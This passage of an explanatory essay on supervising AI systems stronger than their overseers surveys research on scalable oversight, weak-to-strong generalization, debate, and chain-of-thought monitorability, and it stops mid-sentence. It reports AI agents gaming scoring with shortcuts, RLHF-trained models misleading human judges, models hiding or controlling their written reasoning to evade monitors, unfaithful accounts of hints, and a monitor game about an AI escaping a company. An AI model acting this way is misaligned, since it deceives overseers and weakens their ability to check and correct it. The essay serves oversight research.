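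David Manderscheid, the mathematician who wrote the commentary in CNA, says that human mathematicians can't understand most of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October. OpenAI has already retracted some of them because of mistakes. One of the October results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, still simplified the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim, according to *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*, mosregtoday.ru's summary of a Financial Times article. The summary also reports that nobody had verified the proof and that Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it.

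None of these proofs is evidence of closure yet. Specialists have been able to explain most of the proofs they have had time to analyze, but they probably began with the easier ones. A backlog of unexplained proofs could also keep growing simply because machines produce proofs faster than people can read them, even if humans could understand every one.

### Losing the people who can follow

If explaining a proof takes trained people, someone has to keep training them. Park fears that institutions will collect machine-made results while losing the people who can understand them. He notes that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, and that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Research agencies have also withdrawn grants they had already promised.

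This evidence shows that money is short, but not that AI is the cause. Park mainly blames budget cuts and restructuring, along with the tempting idea that nobody needs to pay people for what machines can do. His worry about the consequences is better founded. Researchers who took apart a small neural network that had learned a form of arithmetic found that it used Fourier transforms, which break a pattern down into waves. They recognized this only because they already knew the mathematics.

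Proof checkers don't remove the need for experts either. One team asked an automated system to translate the disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean, a proof checker whose library lacked some of the necessary number theory. The system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. People without expert training might have thought the proof was finished.

One answer is that the machines can teach. Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he uses language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics to him. He still supervises them closely, asking two or three other models to find faults in a promising argument before he reads it critically himself. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, who also appears in the Head Topics interviews, expects AI to become better than people at interpreting proofs as well as producing them.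 Park replies that nobody would attempt heart surgery after only watching videos, because judgement comes from years of supervised practice. That is a good argument against replacing training with an archive of lectures, but a weaker one against using a tutor that sets problems and corrects mistakes, since young Go players have improved with roughly that kind of help.

Go players, however, still have a reason to learn, because they compete against one another. Mathematicians have mostly earned credit by being the first to prove something. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes how this can discourage explanation. He once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping that some young mathematician would write it up properly, but later realised that claiming the result had removed anyone's incentive to do so. AI systems could remove that incentive across a whole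 field.

Manderscheid reports that many mathematicians want doctoral students to earn their degrees partly by digesting proofs, which means simplifying them and explaining them to others. This would reward the skill Park fears losing, but it would be slow. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes him about 50 per cent more productive, even though it can do in minutes some work that would take him hours. As long as he insists on understanding the mathematics, his own brain limits the pace. A university or company that cares mainly about speed will be tempted to stop requiring that understanding.

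### Fields without a clear test

Go players and mathematicians can test whether they have learned something. A player who thinks she understands a new opening can try it against a program and see how each move changes her estimated chance of winning. A student can test his understanding of a proof by trying to prove a similar theorem in Lean, a proof checker that will reject his attempt if it has a gap.

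Medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean, as the Hindustan Times article on unexplained results points out, and their tests are slower. A laboratory can make an alloy that an AI system recommends and measure its strength. But a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks may take five years, so a doctor trying to learn the system's judgement would get one answer in the time that a Go player gets many thousands. She could still learn, but she would have to rely far more on explanations and would have fewer chances to discover that one was wrong.

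In some fields, people don't agree on what counts as success. If an AI system advises judges on how long prison sentences should be, people can measure reoffending, but they can't settle by measurement how much weight to give punishment or mercy. It may also be unclear whether the system is the stronger mind. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

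People in such a field could come to agree with a machine without learning anything from it. Experts already defer to reputation in this way. Beheim describes a Go move that was popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, said the move was poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. Go players can now check a verdict like his with a program. A judge who adopted an AI system's views on sentencing because of its reputation would have no comparable way to find out whether those views were right.

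## Does supervision fail as the capability gap grows?

Developers usually teach an AI system which answers are good through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person compares several answers to the same request and picks the best. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developers train the main system to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method works well as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which they can't, where someone has to approve or reject a million lines of extremely complicated code written by the system.

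Supervising a stronger mind is riskier than checking one of its claims, because the supervisor's judgments shape what it does next. If a supervisor rewards a false answer, the system learns to give more answers like it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise work they can't judge unaided.

### Models that oversee other models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's success depends on the capability gap. They used 14 language models and no people. In each of four games, one side played the overseer and the other tried to beat it.

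Every model received three Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Its general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The other two came from its results in the game, one for playing overseer and one for playing opponent. The difference between the overseer's rating in that role and its opponent's rating in the other gives the overseer's chance of winning, which is 9 per cent against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

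The researchers also calculated what a chain of overseers could achieve. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted one and oversees the next. Every link has to hold, so the chances multiply. Suppose the total gap in general ability is D points, the chain crosses it in n equal steps, and the game gives the overseer a lead of b points when both sides have the same general ability. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, the Elo formula gives the whole chain a chance of success of

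[1/(1 + 10^((D/n − b)/400))]ⁿ

In a game that favours the overseer by 400 points, a single overseer facing a gap of 800 points has a 9 per cent chance of success. The chance is 25 per cent with a chain of two overseers, 33 per cent with four and 27 per cent with eight. Adding overseers makes each step smaller and more reliable, but it also adds steps that can fail. If the game doesn't favour the overseer at all, a chain lowers the chance of success, from 1 per cent with one overseer to 0.3 per cent with four.

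The estimates in the table are for a 400-point gap in general ability, with the best number of overseers for each game.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who plays better with more general ability | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player secretly working against them | Both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | The judge | 51.7% |
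| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot a flaw hidden in a program | Mainly the model hiding the flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must keep an AI system from escaping a fictional company | The monitor | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, whereas a random player would almost never win the others. The encouraging result for debate is that more capable debaters were no better at winning over a given judge, while more capable judges were better at finding the truth.

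Backdoor Code has the opposite pattern because strong models were better at writing flaws that worked, not because they hid them better. The inspector was about as likely to spot a working flaw whether a strong or a weak model had written it. The overseer's losses in this game are therefore weak evidence of whether a weaker mind can understand what a stronger one has done.

All four estimates extrapolate beyond the data. The most capable model in the study had a general rating of 1377 and the least capable 1103, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues reached 400 by extending their fitted lines. They also assume that each model in the chain, once overseen successfully, becomes a reliable overseer, and that a failure at one link doesn't make failure at the next more likely. A person who started such a chain could examine only the first link or two and would have to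 trust the rest.

Even a reliable chain would have to keep working. Suppose developers use one for each new system, each has a 99 per cent chance of success, and a single failure would be permanent. After 69 systems, the chance that none has failed is about one half.

### A slope or a cut-off?

The overseer's estimated chances generally fall gradually as the opponent becomes more capable. The estimates show no capability gap beyond which oversight suddenly stops working, as there would be if something like Towers's 30-point rule applied to supervision. But the Elo formula always gives a smooth curve, so fitting it to wins and losses would hide a sudden drop. The study is therefore better evidence that the rate of decline depends on the task than that the decline is gradual.

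Engels and colleagues allow for two sharp bends in the relation between general ability and skill at a game. Below some minimum ability, a player can't play at all, like a toddler at chess. Above some maximum, further ability doesn't improve play. They tested this with a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The starting player can always win by saying 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. A starting player who knows this will beat any opponent, however intelligent, so even a wide capability gap is no disadvantage to them on this task.

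The minimum is the closest thing in the study to a limit on the weaker mind, but it depends on the overseer's own ability, not on the gap between overseer and opponent. For example, a child who doesn't know how chess pieces move will lose to a club player just as they would to a world champion.

### Students that outperform their teachers

A supervisor's mistakes matter less if the system can learn the right lesson from them. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested this in 2023 by letting a small model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling, which is the best it could do. Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap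 that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of test questions right, the student 75 and the ceiling model 80, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or 75 per cent. A student that only copied its supervisor's answers would also score 60 per cent and so recover nothing.

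Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, which Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when they and their supervisors were close in ability, and almost nothing when the supervisor was weakest. Results were poorest on the task closest to real supervision, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap on that task, and almost never more than 20.

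A student can learn more from a teacher than the teacher knows. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets a third of them wrong, more or less at random. A large model trained on these labels has already read millions of reviews and can tell praise from complaint. Most of the labels fit this distinction and no simple rule produces the rest, so the large model learns to sort reviews properly. But if the small model gets a third wrong because it takes every sarcastic review literally, its errors follow a simple rule, which the large model may learn too.

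Burns and colleagues saw some of this copying. When the gap was large, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they picked up the supervisor's errors. One remedy was to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when the supervisor's labels contradicted them. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language questions from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The method helps only if the student's own predictions are usually right, and it made results worse on some sets of questions.

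Chains had mixed results here as well. Training a medium-sized model first and then using its labels to train the large one helped with chess. It helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

The usual explanation is that the weak labels show the student which of its existing abilities to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this with a proof that, under certain conditions, a strong model can learn a task from a weak teacher and keep what it already knew about other tasks. But this explanation exposes a weakness in the experiments, because the large models had been trained on human writing that included many correct answers to questions like those in the tests. Knowledge that no person has written down might be much harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues add that a system with such knowledge will probably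 also know a lot about how people think, which would make human mistakes easy for it to copy.

### AI agents do the research

Later studies, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), kept the same three training steps and measure. In 2026, AI agents began to do the research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings. The supervisor was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. Both had to predict which of two chat answers people had preferred.

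Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000.

One of their methods shows how a student can make good use of a poor teacher. It estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is and combines the label with the student's own view. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A, and on questions of this sort the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time. The untrained student thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that A is better. The combined odds in favour of A are

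(0.6/0.4) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.375

which is a probability of about 27 per cent, so the student trains mostly towards answer B. This method recovered 78 per cent of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports how well the agents' methods worked on other tasks. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in judging mathematical answers and 47 per cent in judging computer code. The second-best recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full training system, they found no improvement beyond chance. The summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 78 per cent, so the best method may still be untested at that scale.

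A bigger reservation is that the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the right answers. The agents may have shown that a good method for learning from a weak supervisor exists, but people supervising a superhuman system would have no such server, so they would have to recognise a good method without the answers.

The agents also took shortcuts. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to pick it and ignore the teacher. In coding, another ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers still understood the agents' methods, so they were able to find these shortcuts and disqualify the results. Anthropic warns that this understanding may not last, and that agents could one day produce an "alien science" that people struggle to verify.

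In August 2026 Anthropic described a follow-up in which agents looked for ways to reduce ten common failures in AI models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. Here too, the agents could measure their progress with benchmarks.

### Human judges

Experiments with people have mostly tested debate between two AI systems. The clearest successes come from debates about a text that the judge can't see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue over questions about a long story, with a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. People who judged these debates were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people without help. But those judges lacked information more than ability, since anyone could have answered the questions by reading the story.

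In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried to create a gap in knowledge and reasoning instead. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. People recruited online chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Other people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain.

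The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before reading the debate and 53 did afterwards, and guessing could plausibly have produced either number. The group also started well below 50 per cent, so some of its rise may just be a return to normal. A second group, which read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, went from 52 to 63 per cent, but that rise was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. Pooling the two groups gives 61.3 per cent after debate, which is unlikely to be luck, but a supervisor with that accuracy would still approve the false statement almost four times in ten.

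When people in the study read a debate on one question and then answered a related one, 58.4 per cent were right, not significantly better than guessing. Discussing the debate with others afterwards did not help. Combining people's separate votes worked better, and giving confident voters more weight raised group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. More generally, people who were at least 75 per cent sure after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time. A developer could train only on these confident verdicts, but this would leave the hardest questions without supervision.

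*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, and it helped both people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who doubted it. When a single adviser disagreed with judges who held mainstream views, the judges' accuracy dropped from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent. Advisers also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

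Supervision may get worse as an adviser becomes more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which advisers of different strengths argued for whichever answer the experimenters had assigned them. Judges agreed more often with the stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Adding an equally capable opponent can remove much of this harm, as long as one of the two is arguing for the truth.

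Debate has also failed to help in some studies. Carro and colleagues review experiments from 2022 in which short debates did not improve people's answers to hard reading questions. They also cite a large 2024 study with AI judges, in which debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In another study from 2026, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition is reassuring for people who supervise stronger systems, but it means that a debate can't supply knowledge neither debater has.

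Criticism from a single AI system can help people too, if they can check it. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in code. It caught more of the bugs that the researchers had planted than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. A programmer can check a criticism of code by looking at the line in question, but she might not be able to check a criticism of an argument about protein folding, for example.

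### When approval becomes the goal

In all these experiments, the judge's opinion had no effect on the AI system. In training it does, so the system can learn to win approval without doing better work. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models on human approval, then paid people to decide, in three to ten minutes, whether the models' answers were correct.

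The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for computer programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people were likely to try. Nobody had instructed them to mislead anyone. People with a whole day for each answer would surely have caught more mistakes, but developers who need many thousands of judgments can't pay for that much time.

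This complicates the idea of a single capability gap between a supervisor and a system. Training made the models better at persuading people, because it rewarded persuasion, but it did not put them further ahead of people at answering questions. A supervisor's success rate measured before training may therefore overestimate their success afterward.

Debate might limit the damage, since an opponent has a reason to expose a misleading argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this by having a weak judge read a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, then decide the answer's reward. Results from training are mixed so far. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which training through debate made models less likely to game their reward than ordinary training on AI feedback did. They cite another in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning,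 but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### How far models can stand in for people

Engels et al. and Burns et al. used weak models in place of human supervisors. This is inexpensive and lets researchers choose the size of the capability gap. But when Carro et al. had humans and weak models judge the same debates, the results differed.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
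|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion settings) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the decline for the small model Gemma could not. All three models knew far more about the topics than the people did before the debate, so they had less to gain from it and more to lose. To make the models' starting point more like people's, the researchers told some of them to hold false beliefs about the topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13 per cent before debate to 8 per cent after. It may simply have been following its instructions, which differs from a person's reluctance to change their mind.

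In panels of three judges that were copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 18 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. People are not copies of one another, so results from identical models probably make discussion look worse than it would be among people. The results may be a better guide to what happens when a company uses many copies of one model as supervisors.

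The numbers from model studies therefore don't reliably predict how well people will supervise. A success rate at a 400-point gap can't be applied to people, because no one has rated human supervisors in these games. Two of the broader findings are more likely to apply to people, because experiments with human supervisors have had similar results. The form of supervision can matter as much as the size of the gap, and a system that learns from a supervisor's verdicts may also learn the supervisor's mistakes.

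### When the experts disagree

Supervision can also be hard when the supervisor is no less capable than the author. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people rated each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

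At first, the researchers' preferences matched other raters' only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues found 68 per cent agreement among ratings that people felt strongly confident about after discussion. They then kept only pairs of proposals to which a confident rater had given clearly different scores. They estimate that another researcher would agree with that rater on 77 per cent of the 92 remaining pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, that score is only just distinguishable from guessing, and the other models' scores are not distinguishable from guessing.

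Some of the models' errors were crude. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted some models' preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The human ratings were hasty. One reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time might bring the experts closer to agreement, but some disagreed about whether a technique would work at all, and further reading may not settle that.

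Models do much better on questions that an experiment can settle. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts a fixed research problem and measured how much computing they used to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best expert. Choosing experiments also takes judgement, but the model could see from each result whether it had chosen well.

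*TASTE* has no such results, because it uses the researchers' own preferences as the right answers. A model that judged proposals better than the researchers do would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with them, and its score would look the same as that of a model that judged badly. To tell the two models apart, someone would have to carry out both proposals in a disputed pair, which could take months, and then decide which had taught them more.

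## Can a stronger system's account of its own reasoning be followed and trusted?

Someone who can't wait months for results can instead read the system's account of how it reached its answer. Most of the strongest language models write a chain of thought, which is the text they produce while working towards an answer. Readers may be unable to follow this text, or they may follow it easily and come away with a reason that isn't the real one. A mechanic who wants to replace a car's brake pads might give the owner an explanation full of terms she doesn't know. He might instead tell her in plain words that the pads are worn. That explanation is clearer, but it would leave her worse informed if his real reason is that the garage has ordered too many pads.

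### Why models write their reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the text can be revealing. Its 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, which compete with one another. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next word. Suppose there are 100 layers, and each can do one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. A calculation of 1,000 steps won't fit, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does in long division. The paper therefore argues that on hard enough problems, some of the information the model relies on must appear in the text.

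That doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* concedes that a model could give words completely different meanings that nobody can decode. The argument also doesn't cover easier problems, which a model can solve within its layers without writing anything. The researchers called the opportunity "fragile" because later changes in training or design could remove it.

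### Does the text stay readable?

Some chains of thought have already drifted away from ordinary English. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* collects fragments such as "Glean disclaim disclaim" and "Synergy customizing illusions". These chains of thought also use the word "watchers", which apparently means human overseers, as a reader can work out from context. The longer fragments may carry a meaning, or they may be verbal tics that don't affect the answer. Developers usually reward a model for its final answer and not for the wording of its reasoning, so that training does little to keep the wording normal.

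*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures. Legibility is whether a person could follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A chain that consists only of "so it must be 42" is perfectly legible but has almost no coverage. A language model grades both, which makes it easy to track many models over time, but its grades can't replace testing whether people can follow the reasoning.

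During 2026, missing text in chains of thought became a bigger problem than strange text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model released that September, describes chains of thought that were shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly empty. Even at the same length, Astra's chains usually revealed less about its behaviour, though the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. When the researchers stopped Astra from writing any reasoning, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

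One would expect a more capable mind to write out less of its reasoning. A child may work out 7 × 8 by adding eight sevens on paper, while an adult just writes 56. As a model improves, it too can do more without writing out the steps, which leaves a weaker mind less to read. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. It found that models that start out better at predicting text can reason better without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for this link and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

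A model's design can also affect how much of its reasoning appears in text. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which the model passes information through the same layers several times before it produces a word. This saves computing power but lets more steps happen without appearing in the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to design. Two months later, the study he helped lead found that some design changes do improve reasoning without text, which gave his critics some support. Several of them were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed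 out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how several OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

More intensive training doesn't always make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes improved monitorability as a side effect of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Training a model to be checkable

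Developers can also train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker mind can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school mathematics problems. They had found that a model trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that were harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when they judged them. The remedy borrows the prover and verifier of complexity theory, and each round of training has three parts:

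1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A strong model, the "helpful" prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Another copy, the "sneaky" prover, learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The next verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, which makes it harder to fool. Over successive rounds, people also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, though the method had trained the prover to satisfy only a small model. This is encouraging because developers might not need a person to read every solution during training.

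The same training that made the helpful prover's solutions easier to check also made people less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so a dishonest model became harder to catch. The helpful prover also gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone, a shortfall researchers call the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it learns to make its solutions easier to check, by dividing the work between two models. One model solves the problem and is left unchanged, so its accuracy stays the same. A second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The researchers found that the solutions became clearer, but they have not yet measured the improvement with human readers.

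A translator can be faithful only to the solution the solver wrote down. If the solver reached its answer in some other way, readers get a clear account of reasoning it didn't use. This may not matter in mathematics, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. It matters much more to a doctor who wants to know why a system recommended one drug over another.

### Planting a hint

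It's hard to test whether a model's stated reason is the real one when nobody knows the real one, so researchers supply a reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

A switch can also happen by chance. Suppose a model chooses C in 20 of 100 attempts without the hint and in 70 of 100 with it. About 50 of those 70 answers are due to the hint, and the model would have given the other 20 anyway. Even a completely honest model would therefore need to credit the hint in only

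50 ÷ 70 ≈ 71 per cent

of the cases in which it answered C. A rate below 100 per cent isn't automatically a sign of a false account, but many of the measured rates are far below 71.

A 2025 study by Anthropic found that reasoning models acknowledged some types of hint only 25 per cent of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). The 2026 study checked the chain of thought and the final answer separately. When open-weight models, which anyone can download, followed a misleading hint, words related to it appeared in 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) found an even wider gap between the two in three models.

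| Model | Chains of thought that acknowledge the hint | Answers that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The hint usually appears in these models' chains of thought but almost never in their answers, which is a good reason for developers to give inspectors the full text.

The high figures in the middle column need some caution, because a model's account can mention a hint without stating that it affected the answer. For example, "The professor says C, but let me work it out" mentions the professor but implies that the professor had no influence. The results depend heavily on how strictly researchers treat such remarks. In *Lie to Me*, a language model acting as judge rated 69.7 per cent of the accounts faithful, while a method that relied partly on matching word patterns gave 82.6 per cent.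 The gap was 43 percentage points for hints that invite a model to agree with the user. Hints that apply social pressure produced less faithful accounts than hints that involve breaking a rule.

### What developers have reported since 2025

A supervisor may not need a complete account of a model's reasoning, as long as the text gives away the things that matter. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built tests around this more modest aim. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads its chain of thought and answers a question about it. The monitor may have to say whether a planted hint changed the answer, which steps the first model took, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score is

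share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that always raises the alarm catches every real case but scores zero, because it clears none of the innocent ones.

Early results were good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors did better when the chains of thought were longer, and monitors that read the chains did far better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. In April 2026 OpenAI released many of the tests so that other developers could report their own scores.

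Astra did worse than its predecessor at most lengths of text. Much of the decline came from short and empty chains, but in two of the tests it persisted when the chains were long. In one of these, about health questions, the planted change was a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did, which reverses the pattern in the hint studies. A supervisor therefore can't assume that the chain of thought always discloses more than the final answer.

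A model's chain of thought is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer if the model can control what the text looks like, so researchers also want to know whether it can. In March 2026 this seemed a minor worry. OpenAI titled its article on a study of the question *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, researchers gave more than 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word, and most complied less than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", used the word, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times.

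Six months later OpenAI ran such tests on Astra. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 had followed it 1.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent. When Astra was asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else, it wrote an easily readable chain of thought about sunlight on a wooden desk, then gave the right answer.

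That question required only memory. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, which fits the argument that long calculations have to be written out. It also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when instructed to. The next model was better at this in some tests, according to OpenAI's November report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

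OpenAI doesn't yet know why control increased. In the March study, reinforcement learning had reduced control more than tenfold, but Astra's rose during reinforcement learning. One possible cause is training that grades the chain of thought itself, because a model punished for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave it out of the text and follow it anyway. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra. It had accidentally graded some earlier models' chains of thought, and judged that this probably had no substantial effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI's evidence answered about 80 per cent of the reviewer's initial concern.

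Training may also be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. If a reader would have had a 25 per cent chance of guessing the answer and is certain of it after reading the chain, the chain has supplied

log₂(1 ÷ 0.25) = 2 bits

of information. No monitor takes part, so the model doesn't learn to please one. The method improved monitorability in all three of the deliberately degraded models that the researchers tried it on. It rewards text that predicts the answer, however, and an invented argument for C predicts C just as well as an admission that the professor recommended it. The method may therefore be better at restoring missing reasoning than at replacing a false reason with the true one.

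### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model as it works, so their evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero came from such numbers. One of the simplest tools is a probe, a small program that learns to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from these numbers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites work from 2026 in which probes showed that models settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still deciding.

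Probes show what information is present in a model but not how the model uses it. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at individual answers. They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's internal workings using millions of "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a particular number. For a given question, they could then calculate which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others.

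They asked the model for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 = 4, and that the answer was therefore 4. This looks like a calculation that happens to confirm the user's result. The features told a different story. The influence ran backwards from the user's 4 to the supposed cosine:

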